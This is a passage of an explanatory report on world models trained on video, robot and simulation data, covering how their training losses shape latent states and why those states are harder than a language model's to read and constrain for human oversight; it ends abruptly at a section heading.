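# World models trained on non-human data: how they differ from language models and what their opacity means for oversight

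## What world models are and what data they learn from

A world model is a machine-learning system that represents the state of an environment, such as a tabletop, a road or the atmosphere, and predicts how that state will change, often in response to an action. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of human-written text. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) says the difference is that a world model should answer what-if questions, such as what happens if someone moves an object or opens a door, even when that action never occurred in its training data.

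The difference matters for oversight, meaning people's ability to check what a system is doing, correct it and stop it. A language model takes in words and puts out words, so a supervisor can at least read its input and output. A world model may take in video and put out a motor command, and in between it computes with long lists of numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell from a model's internals what it represents and why it acts. Language models are opaque too, and researchers disagree about which kind is more opaque.

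The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and uses it to try out actions before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks, and then to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who by the late 1980s had given up on such models because "the world is its own best model". SHRDLU's author wrote its block world by hand, so he could look up where any block stood. Deep learning revived the idea by letting a neural network build the internal model from data, which made the model's contents harder to look up.

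### A robot arm, a cup and one turn of the loop

Suppose a cup stands on a table in front of a robot arm, with a camera to one side, and the arm has to push the cup to the far edge of a mat. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system that works this way, V-JEPA 2-AC, built at Meta. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict latent states rather than pixels. In the paper, the arm reached for, grasped and carried cups and boxes. Pushing would use the same system, and the numbers that follow come from the paper.

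The true state of the scene includes every physical fact about it, such as where the cup stands, how heavy it is, and how much the mat grips. Nobody, including the robot, has direct access to all of that. The system receives an observation, here a 256 by 256 pixel image, plus seven numbers for the arm's pose (three for position, three for orientation, and one for the gripper).

An encoder turns the picture into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the model's current situation. V-JEPA 2's encoder divides the picture into a 16-by-16 grid and produces 1,408 numbers for each cell, about 360,000 in all. Engineers did not assign any of these numbers to represent the cup's position or weight.

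The dynamics model then takes the latent state, the arm's pose and a candidate action, and predicts the latent state a quarter of a second later. An action is a change in the seven pose numbers. If the gripper rests against the cup and the action is "five centimetres left", a good prediction is close to the list of numbers that the encoder would produce from a picture of the cup five centimetres further left. Feeding each prediction back into the model with another action produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. Rollouts let the system predict the effects of several actions in a row, but each step after the first starts from a prediction, and Assran and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the chain grows.

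Then the planner searches for a good action. The operator supplies a photograph of the cup where it should end up, and the encoder turns that into a latent state as well. A cost function scores each candidate sequence of actions by how far its predicted end state lies from the goal state:

cost(a₁ … a_T) = ‖ P(a₁ … a_T ; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

Here z is the current latent state, s is the arm's pose, and P is the latent state at the end of a rollout through actions a₁ to a_T. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. In one set of tests, the planner drew 800 random candidate actions, kept those with the smallest sums, and drew new candidates near them, for ten rounds in total. The search looked only one step ahead and took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. The arm then carried out the action, the camera took a new picture, and the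 search began again.

In tests at two labs that had supplied no training data, the arm picked up and placed a cup in an average of 80% of trials and a box in 65%. The researchers supplied two intermediate photographs for each pick-and-place task, tried camera positions by hand until one worked, and capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the model's training data. A person can understand and change a goal photograph or a cap on movement, but can't easily do the same with the 360,000 numbers in the middle.

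Some world models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an observation such as an image. V-JEPA 2-AC plans without one, so an operator cannot watch the future it predicts for the cup. Assran and colleagues ran the same tasks with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip maker Nvidia whose predictions a person can view. Cosmos needed four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates in each round, and failed every pick-and-place trial. The team had adapted Cosmos to the robot in what they believed was the first attempt to control a robot with it, so the result is weak evidence of how good a viewable model could get.

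### Where the data come from

Non-human data means training data other than human language. The easiest kind to get is existing video. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from more than a million hours of it, mostly from YouTube, by predicting the latent states of masked patches. A successor, V-JEPA 2.1, followed in 2026, as did *LeVJEPA* (2026), a recipe for training on video with fewer ad hoc tricks. Ordinary footage shows a lot of physics, such as dropped things falling or a ball rolling behind a box and coming out the other side. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a model can generalise, and that only the internet offers enough of it. But a clip of a hand pushing a cup doesn't record the command that moved the hand.

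Robot and sensor logs supply that record because they pair each observation with an action, but they are scarce. V-JEPA 2-AC's dynamics model learned from under 62 hours of robot footage, about 1/16,000 of the video used to train its encoder. 钛媒体's *世界模型变天了*, a Chinese trade-press survey of November 2026, puts the cost of recording a real robot at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. Driving companies can collect logs more easily because their fleets produce them as they work. Baidu's robotaxis have covered more than 350 million kilometres, which gives the company real traffic data for checking Apollo World, a model that simulates how cars, cyclists and pedestrians react to the robotaxi.

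Simulation gets around the shortage. A conventional physics engine can compute what happens when a gripper meets a cup as many times as needed, and it also gives the exact position and speed of everything in the scene, which no camera does. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how Nvidia and its partners, who long used simulators to teach robots to walk, now use them to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. In games, a system can generate its own data by self-play. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) played Go, chess and shogi against itself and learned a latent dynamics model of each game, which it used for planning instead of the rules. A learned world model can also replace the physics engine. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates scenes that a person or a software agent can move through in real time. In October, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*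 (Gangwar, 2026) reported on its successor, Genie 4, which adds sound and is so far available only to selected testers.

The last source is scientific measurement. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to produce a ten-day forecast. It has no action input because nobody controls the weather. Its inputs and outputs are much easier to interpret than a robot model's because they are temperature, wind and pressure at named places and heights, though the layers between are as obscure as any network's. Genome models fit the definition less well. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. This is a language model's training task applied to DNA instead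 of human writing, and it does not involve a state changing over time.

### How human the non-human data are

Nearly all of this data reflects human choices. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest pool of YouTube video to resemble a target mix of existing datasets, nearly all of which contain clips of people doing things such as cooking, gesturing and handling objects. They reduced the amount of cartoons and clip art and set by hand how often each source appeared in training, so nearly a third of the samples came from tutorial videos. The filtering raised average scores on their recognition tests by 1.4 points. The encoder therefore learned from video that some people had chosen to film and others had chosen to keep, and its latent states probably carry more detail about hands and kitchens than about landslides, for example.

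The robot logs also depend on people, since a person steered the arm in every clip that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from. Nvidia's GR00T 2, announced on 9 November 2026, relies on people even more. The Huxiu reporter 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, gives its training mix as about 403,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore, 10,000 hours of people using a handheld gripper, and 23,500 hours of remotely steered robots. By that count, more than nine-tenths of the data show human bodies at work. As Nvidia added more of the human video, the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Even the weather archive behind GraphCast, which seems the least human of these sources, combines measurements with the output of a physics model that meteorologists wrote.

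Some world models also use language. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* announcement, users change a scene by typing what they want, and models from the company's Gemini family help to keep the scene coherent. World Labs, a startup that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, went further with *Atlas* (2026), training a single network from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. V-JEPA 2 learned without any text, but Assran and colleagues later connected its encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos as well as or better than other systems of its size on several tests.

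These hybrids are now the norm in robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. GR00T 2 belongs to a newer type, the world action model, which predicts the coming camera frames and the robot's movements together. In Nvidia's set-up, a separate reasoning model plans the task and checks progress. Such a system produces a task plan and predicted frames, which give a person more to inspect than V-JEPA 2-AC does. Developers may drop the predicted frames under commercial pressure, though. 钛媒体 reports that G0.7, a robot model that the Chinese company Galaxea released on 24 November, predicts video only during training. Once deployed, it produces each action directly in just 60 milliseconds, because generating frames first takes too long.

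### World models inside sequence models

Language models, like world models, may form an internal picture of an environment rather than learning only word statistics. Evidence for this comes from a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model, on transcripts of the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules, and learned to predict the next move. The researchers then trained probes, which are small models that try to recover a quantity people have chosen from a network's internal numbers. The probes recovered which squares were empty and which colour held each of the others. The researchers also intervened by changing the internal numbers so that a probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves shifted to ones that were legal on that board.

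How far this applies to large language models is less clear. Quanta Magazine sides with the sceptics, who think these systems mostly hold "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole. The evidence is a model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers closed a random 1% of the streets, which should not happen to a model with a proper internal street map. The two findings are compatible, because a probe can recover a board position even if the network arrives at it through hundreds of local rules, and those rules may fail in situations that the training data never covered.

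General-purpose models that grew out of language models have started to work as robot controllers. 钛媒体 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a simulated test with a two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. Physical competence therefore doesn't separate world models from language models, though the result doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 contains a coherent model of the scene. The two differ in what data they learn from, what they output, and whether people can read those data or outputs.

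### Renderers, simulators and planners

The term "world model" now covers many different systems, so Li proposed sorting them by what they produce in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). A renderer produces observations, usually video, that are meant to look right. A simulator produces state, meaning geometry and physics accurate enough for an engineer or another program to compute with. A planner produces actions. Li uses "planner" for a whole system, whereas in the cup example it meant only the search step. She describes renderers as the most commercially mature and planners as the least, with most robot demonstrations still limited to short tasks in controlled laboratories.

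The Physical Intelligence Team object that this scheme sorts models by their outputs and doesn't specify what the internal representation is or how to build it. One network could produce all three kinds of output. The objection has some force for oversight, because two systems in the same category may differ completely in how much of their internal state anyone can read. V-JEPA 2 also fits the scheme badly, because it outputs a latent state, which is not a picture, a set of physical quantities, or an action.

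| System | Developer and date | What it puts out | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Meta, June 2025 | Latent states | None |
| GWM-1 | Runway, December 2025 | Video, frame by frame | Renderer |
| Atlas | World Labs, September 2026 | Images, video and 3D scenes | Renderer and simulator |
| Genie 4 | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Explorable scenes with sound | Renderer |
| Apollo World | Baidu, November 2026 | Simulated traffic, with camera and lidar readings | Simulator |
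| GR00T 2 | Nvidia, November 2026 | Robot actions and future frames | Planner |
| CloudRobo-WM1.2 | Huawei Cloud, November 2026 | Robot actions | Planner |

In practice, the categories overlap. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a video generator that also accepts robot commands and has a version for robotic manipulation. Tesla and Waymo use world models mainly in development. Tesla uses its models to evaluate and train new driving software, and Waymo's February 2026 model simulates traffic for its robotaxis.

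Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design, left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and told a conference in July 2026 that large language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). World Labs agreed in September to join the chip maker AMD for $8.2 billion, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. World Labs (2026) expects the deal to close by the end of the year, with its cofounder Fei-Fei Li becoming AMD's chief scientist. OpenAI confirmed on 13 November that it had dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its core research group.

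## What training fixes in the internal state and what it leaves open

Engineers choose a loss, a formula that scores how wrong a model's outputs are, but nobody decides what the numbers in the latent state should mean. An optimiser adjusts the network until the loss is low. The latent state therefore tends to contain information that helps lower the loss, and may leave out the rest. This means an overseer can learn something about a model from its loss formula before looking inside.

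### Four losses and what each one keeps

A language model's loss scores its predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one:

loss = −Σ ln p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

A language model's loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the token that comes next. Its internal state has to keep any information from the earlier text that changes those probabilities, such as who is speaking or whether the cup was last on the table or the floor. It can drop anything that never affects what people write next. The model outputs probabilities over a vocabulary that people can read, and none of the world-model losses provides such an output.

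Dreamer learns by redrawing its camera image. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present its third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Its world model minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

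L_pred = −ln p(image | z, h) − ln p(reward | z, h) − ln p(continue | z, h)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

Here z is the latent state for the current moment and h is a running memory of earlier ones. L_pred is high when the decoder reconstructs the image badly, or when the model mispredicts the reward (the task's score) or whether the episode continues. In the other two terms, q is the encoder's estimate of z after the image arrives, and p is the dynamics model's estimate before it arrives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two estimates are. The stop-gradient, sg, holds one estimate fixed in each term, so L_dyn trains the dynamics model to match the encoder, while L_rep, at a tenth of the weight, pushes the encoder towards states that are easier to predict. The floor of 1 removes that pressure once the two estimates are close,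 so discarding more information to make prediction trivial no longer lowers the loss.

*MuDreamer* (2024) points out that the decoder forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state. In practice the state has limited capacity, and the decoder's error is summed over pixels, so wallpaper that fills half the picture counts for far more than a ball four pixels wide, even in a game that depends on the ball. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier versions of Dreamer needed different settings for cluttered 3D scenes and for games where single pixels matter. When they stopped each training signal in turn from shaping the hidden state, they found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting reward.

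A JEPA never has to redraw anything. Its loss compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces when the next image arrives. On its own this loss has a useless solution, which researchers call collapse: an encoder that turns every image into the same list of numbers makes prediction perfect. V-JEPA 2 belongs to a family of models that avoid collapse with a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder, whose outputs serve as the targets. Theorists understand that arrangement only partly. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replace it with one explicit penalty:

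loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The predicted state is ẑ, the encoder's state is z, and Z is a batch of latent states. SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation, projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution along each one is from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder produces a spike in every direction, so it receives a large penalty. The weight λ is 0.1.

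LeWorldModel describes each frame with only 192 numbers, which capture some physical quantities much better than others. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, recovered the gripper's position with a correlation of 0.991. The correlation was only 0.095 for the speed of the arm's joints and 0.124 for the direction the gripper faced. Part of the reason may be that the encoder takes one frame at a time, and a still picture shows speed only indirectly. But another model, DINO-WM, whose vision encoder had already learned from about 124 million images, reached 0.763 for joint speed. The frames evidently contained information about speed that a linear probe couldn't recover from LeWorldModel's 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues also separately trained a decoder, only to visualize the latent numbers, and its pictures showed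 the layout of the scene but not the gripper's exact angle.

MuZero and TD-MPC2 learn latent states mainly in order to predict reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives TD-MPC2's loss in simplified form:

loss = (r̂ − r)² + (V̂ − V)² + ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(zₜ₊₁)‖²

A world model can be trained with a loss that has three terms. The first compares predicted and actual reward, the second does the same for value (the total reward still to come), and the third keeps successive latent states consistent. MuZero's loss has terms for reward, value and the choice of move, but none that compares its hidden state with the board. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

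If two situations bring the same rewards whatever the agent does, such a model can give them the same latent state. Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a cup, and nobody thought to penalise knocking over the glass beside it. As long as the glass doesn't get in the cup's way, training doesn't require the model to represent it, and if the state omits the glass, no probe can find it there. The omission needn't hurt performance. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) reports strong results on 104 control tasks with one set of settings, and describes a single agent trained to do 80 of them. An overseer therefore can't learn much from high task scores about whether a model represents anything that doesn't affect reward.

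### Predicting touch makes stiffness readable

Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that its information reaches the latent state in a readable form. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness. They trained JEPA-style models that differed only in which sensor streams they received and which they had to predict. They then tried to read each property from the latent state with a linear probe. They scored the probes by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

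A model that received touch readings but didn't have to predict them scored −0.01 for stiffness. One that predicted touch without receiving it scored 0.43, and one that did both scored 0.50. A separate network that learned stiffness directly from the same observations reached 0.78, so the observations did contain information about stiffness.

The prediction horizon also mattered. A vision-only model that predicted one step ahead located the object with an R² of 0.05, and adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised this to 0.90. With a weaker SIGReg penalty, the one-step model reached 0.85, so the size of the gain depends on the settings. Adding the longer predictions raised the R² for velocity in every setting, for instance from 0.30 to 0.64 under the weaker penalty.

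This is fairly good news for oversight, since a team that wants contact force to be readable can add it to the prediction targets. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from real robots. But a low probe score doesn't prove that a model ignores a quantity. Drag scored only 0.12 in clips dominated by contact, where even the direct network scored only 0.41. The probe did better on free glides, though still well below what the observations allowed. Yet as drag increased, the model's forecasts of glide distance shortened at 1.04 times the true rate.

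### The same predictions from different numbers

Even when a loss forces a quantity into the latent state, it rarely settles which numbers carry it. Take a trained model with encoder E, dynamics model F and decoder D, and choose any reversible recoding M of the latent state. Then build a second model:

E₂(image) = M(E(image))

F₂(z, a) = M(F(M⁻¹(z), a))

D₂(z) = D(M⁻¹(z))

The new encoder applies the recoding M to the old encoder's output. The new dynamics model undoes the recoding with M⁻¹, makes the old prediction for action a, and applies M to the result. The new decoder applies M⁻¹ and then decodes the result as before. Each M cancels against an M⁻¹, so the two models produce the same picture from the same image and actions. If the engineer adjusts the cost function in the same way, the planner also chooses the same actions. No test of outputs can distinguish the models, although their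 internal numbers may differ everywhere.

Suppose an object is at position x = 3 metres and moves at a constant velocity of v = 1 metre per second. One model stores the pair (3, 1). Another stores

u = (x + v)/√2 and w = (x − v)/√2

which is the same pair after a 45-degree turn with one axis flipped.

| | Original numbers (x, v) | Recoded numbers (u, w) |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | (3, 1) | (2.83, 1.41) |
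| Rule for the next second | new x = x + v; new v = v | new u = (3u − w)/2; new w = (u + w)/2 |
| State one second later | (4, 1) | (3.54, 2.12) |
| How to read the position | x = 4 | (u + w)/√2 = 4 |

Both models put the object at 4 metres. In the second, neither number is a position or a velocity, and u is the sum of a distance and a speed, which isn't a physical quantity. Training also leaves open how a language model's inner layers represent information, but its last step has to produce output in a fixed vocabulary.

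Training does rule out some recodings. A JEPA's loss measures squared distances, and SIGReg pushes for the same bell curve in every direction, so doubling one latent number changes the loss. A rotation R doesn't, because it preserves lengths:

‖Rẑ − Rz‖² = ‖R(ẑ − z)‖² = ‖ẑ − z‖²

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) applies this identity to models whose latent state rotates with the scene. Wang proves that these models' relative prediction error and squared distance to a goal do not depend on the scene's orientation.

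Nonlinear recodings can survive training as well. For example, if the latent states form a two-dimensional cloud with a bell-curve spread, each point can be turned about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. Straight lines through the centre become spirals, but the distribution stays the same, so SIGReg doesn't penalise the change. If the dynamics model predicted perfectly before the twist, a version rebuilt for the twisted states also predicts perfectly, and the loss stays at its minimum. A linear probe for position would do badly, because position no longer lies along any single direction.

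### When only rotations remain

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves conditions under which LeJEPA training makes the learned latent state equal to the true state variables up to a linear map. This guarantee, called linear identifiability, rules out nonlinear distortions and means that a linear probe can recover every true variable. LeJEPA is the 2025 training recipe from which LeWorldModel takes its SIGReg penalty.

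LeJEPA itself has no dynamics model. It takes pairs of related observations, such as two nearby video frames, and pulls their latent states together:

minimise the average of ‖z′ − z‖², subject to z ~ N(0, I)

The condition on the right means that the latent numbers are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, which is the ideal case in which SIGReg has fully succeeded. A twist now raises the loss because there is no dynamics model between z and z′ to undo it.

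Klindt and colleagues make three assumptions about the world. The true variables are independent of one another, both in their values and in how they change. The process is stationary, so the first and second observations have the same overall distribution. Each variable's next value is some function of its current value plus noise that doesn't depend on that value. For the main theorem they add that the variables are Gaussian, meaning they follow bell curves, and that all of them change at the same rate:

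y′ = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) · η

Here y is the list of N true variables, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values in the first and second observations.

Under these conditions the average distance can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches that minimum only if z = Qy, where Q is a rotation, possibly with flips. The result holds for practically any encoder with as many outputs as there are true variables, whatever its architecture. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics step by step, though they took some standard background results as axioms.

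The key step compares straight features with bent ones. Every latent number has the same variance, so a small distance between z and z′ means a high correlation, and the best feature is the one that persists most from one observation to the next. Let ρ = 0.9. The plain variable y then correlates with y′ at 0.9. For a quadratic feature, take y² − 1. Squaring the formula for y′ and averaging over the noise shows that y′² − 1 has an expected value of ρ²(y² − 1), so this feature correlates at only 0.9² = 0.81. A cubic feature correlates at 0.729, and higher degrees do worse still. Features of different degree don't correlate with each other, so a mixture scores the weighted average. If 80% of a feature's variance is linear and 20% is quadratic, its correlation is

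0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882

Any nonlinearity lowers the correlation, so the best features are linear. A linear feature adds 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss, and the mixed one adds 0.236. The Gaussian condition also makes the features uncorrelated, which leaves only rotations and flips undetermined.

The margin between the straight and mixed features shrinks as the paired observations get closer together. At ρ = 0.99, the straight feature scores 0.99 and the mixed one 0.988. Klindt and colleagues prove that if training stops with the loss δ above its optimum, the nonlinear part of the latent state has a variance of at most δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For a single variable of variance 1, an excess of 0.036 allows up to 0.2 of the variance to be nonlinear when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 0.99, the same excess gives a bound of about 1.8, which is more than the total variance and so rules out nothing. An overseer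 who has only the video doesn't know the true ρ, and so can't compute δ.

Within the class of worlds that the three assumptions define, only Gaussian variables give the guarantee. For other distributions the most persistent feature still rises steadily with the true variable, but it bends, like a speedometer with unevenly spaced marks. To see why, suppose that the straight feature y is the most persistent one. The variable's probability density p must then satisfy

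K · (ln p)′ = −μy

where K is the strength of the noise and μ is the rate at which the feature fades. Integrating gives ln p = −μy²/(2K) + constant. This is a downward parabola, and a density whose logarithm is a downward parabola is a bell curve.

Besides following a bell curve, the variables have to change at similar speeds. Suppose a slow variable has ρ = 0.99, a fast one has ρ = 0.9, and the encoder has two outputs. The square of the slow variable correlates at 0.98, higher than the fast variable's 0.9, so the encoder does best by using both outputs for the slow variable and dropping the fast one. Klindt and colleagues saw this in their experiments, and their analysis gives a limit of a factor of two between the fastest and slowest rates. In a video, lighting may change slowly and a collision quickly, and an overseer usually cares about the collision.

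Ordinary motion also breaks the independence assumption. In the worked example, the next position was x + v, so the change in position depends on velocity. Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that quantities relevant to a task are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. They describe their case as "arguments rather than evidence".

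### Recovery with random and goal-directed data

In synthetic tests that satisfied the assumptions, recovery was nearly perfect, with R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 hidden variables. At 4,096 variables R² dropped to 0.66, but it returned to 0.999 when the team increased the training batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples. These tests were somewhat easier than real use because the encoder's structure matched the function that had scrambled the variables, and no one can ensure that match for a real camera. When the team varied the shape of the distribution, recovery was best for the bell curve, though with SIGReg it stayed high for many heavier-tailed shapes.

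A harder test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The encoder received 64-by-64-pixel images, and the true state was the pair of joint angles. In one condition, the team drew the angles at random from bell curves and paired them by the formula above. A linear map between the angles and the latent state reached an R² of 0.95 for any ρ of 0.9 or more. In the other condition, the angles came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm toward goals. A linear map from the true angles then explained at most half of the variation in the latent state, whatever the spacing between the paired frames.

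An overseer usually wants the reverse, to read the angles from the latent state, and those results were more mixed. With frames eight steps apart, a linear probe recovered the shoulder angle with an R² of 0.80 and the wrist angle with 0.78. With adjacent frames, the values were 0.71 and −0.03. So goal-directed data didn't always remove the information, but one joint could be readable while the other was not. An overseer without the true angles would have had no direct way to notice that a joint was unreadable.

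Several assumptions failed at once in that condition. The controller favoured two wrist positions, the two joints changed at different speeds, and some angles wrapped around past a half turn. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian data. The team also scored every encoder on the same test images, whose poses followed a Gaussian distribution, so part of the drop may come from poses that the controller rarely visited.

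Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk. Most robot data are very different, because they record people at work or robots that people steered. A person who wants a cup reaches for it rather than moving each joint at random. A robot that moved at random in a real kitchen would break things, so the advice is much easier to follow in simulation.

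The team also tested encoders with fewer outputs than there are true variables, which matters because nobody knows how many true variables a kitchen has. With eight true variables, such an encoder kept some directions intact and dropped the rest, instead of partly encoding all of them. What determines which directions it keeps is an open question.

A further test added a dynamics model, without actions, to the LeJEPA recipe. Recovery hardly changed: it was 0.989 without a dynamics model, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. This is encouraging for LeWorldModel, which has a dynamics model, but it isn't proof, because a flexible dynamics model can compensate for a twist in the latent state without changing the loss, as the spiral example showed.

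### A speed limit in rotated coordinates

Klindt and colleagues prove that if every condition holds and the latent state is an exact rotation of the true variables, planning in the latent state gives the same actions at the same cost as planning with the true variables. The proof requires costs to be rotation-invariant, meaning that their values don't change when all the states are rotated together. It also assumes a correct dynamics model, and whether a learned one is correct needs separate tests.

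The squared distance to a goal stays the same under this recoding. If the goal in the worked example is to stand still at position 5, or (5, 0), then the squared distance from the current state (3, 1) is 2² + 1² = 5. In the recoded numbers, the goal is (3.54, 3.54), the current state is (2.83, 1.41), and the squared distance is again 5.

V-JEPA 2-AC's planner scores a plan by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted state and the goal, and rotating the internal state can change that sum. Suppose one plan misses the goal by 2 in position and 1 in velocity, and another misses by 2.9 in position and 0 in velocity. They score 3 and 2.9, so the planner prefers the second plan, which has the lower score. After a 45-degree rotation of the same states, they score 2.83 and 4.10, and it prefers the first. An arbitrary rotation left over from training can therefore affect what the robot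 does.

The team used the Reacher encoders for a simple test of the planning result. They drew a straight line from the latent state of a starting image to that of a goal image and looked up the closest stored image at each point along it. Over 30 pairs, the encoder trained on random angles gave paths about as direct as the ideal, while the encoder trained on the controller's data gave longer ones. The test measured the geometry of the latent state and did not involve a planner moving an arm.

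A speed limit isn't rotation-invariant, because it constrains one particular variable. Suppose an overseer wants to cap speed at 1.5 metres per second and mistakes w, the second latent number, for the speed. The current state has w = 1.41, so it passes. An object at position 5 moving at 3 metres per second also passes, at twice the permitted speed, because its w is (5 − 3)/√2 = 1.41. The correct rule in these coordinates is |u − w|/√2 ≤ 1.5, and writing it requires knowing the rotation.

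Klindt and colleagues' list of suitable cost functions also includes weighted sums and quadratic formulas that an engineer writes directly in the learned coordinates. A planner can optimise these, but an engineer who penalises the second latent number in the example is penalising position minus velocity, probably without realising it. When the same appendix transfers a standard control problem to the latent state, it rotates the cost matrix along with everything else, which requires knowing Q. Limits on actions can cause a similar problem. Wang found that capping each component of an action separately, which treats diagonal directions differently from the axes, broke the exact symmetry of a planner's behaviour even when the model itself was perfectly symmetric.

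Someone therefore has to use measurements from outside the model, such as a simulator's records or motion-capture data, to find which direction represents speed. The theorem makes this much easier. If the latent state is a rotation of N true variables and speed is one of them, then speed is a weighted sum of the N latent numbers, and N sufficiently different examples with known speeds are enough to solve for the weights. In the worked example, two are enough. The state (2.83, 1.41) has speed 1 and the state (5.66, 1.41) has speed 3, which gives speed = 0.71u − 0.71w. A model with 192 latent numbers would need at least 192 labelled frames, and more if the measurements are noisy, which is still a modest amount of work. Without the theorem, an overseer couldn't know in advance that any weighted sum gives speed, or that a sum that fits the labelled examples will also be correct for other states.

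The loss does not favour any rotation over another, so a retrained model may end up with a different one, and the overseer would have to fit the weights again after each training run. The Reacher results also suggest checking each limited quantity separately against fresh measurements, since a good fit for the shoulder was weak evidence of a good fit for the wrist.

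## Why a language model's internal states can be read as words

In the worked example, an overseer needed outside measurements to find which combination of latent numbers represented speed. A language model's hidden layers can also encode the same information in many different ways, because a later layer can undo any recoding that an earlier one applies. But the last layer has to produce scores for words, and people already know what the words mean.

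### From the last state to a score for every word

At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final list is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

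Suppose a toy model has two numbers in its state and three words in its vocabulary. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "cup", (0, 1) for "mat" and (−1, 0) for "arm". A final state of (2, 1) gives "cup" a score of 2, "mat" 1 and "arm" −2, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. Each row is a direction labeled with a word. Researchers don't need to fit a probe to get the label, because training lowers the loss by making the "cup" row score high where people wrote "cup".

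The logit lens applies the same matrix to a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, tests it on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about the animal that spins webs. From layer 15, the logit lens gives filler such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

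The logit lens can misread a middle layer, because that layer doesn't have to use the final layer's coordinates. If a middle layer of the toy model keeps its two numbers in reverse order, it stores (1, 2) where the final layer will hold (2, 1), and the logit lens wrongly outputs "mat".

### The Jacobian lens

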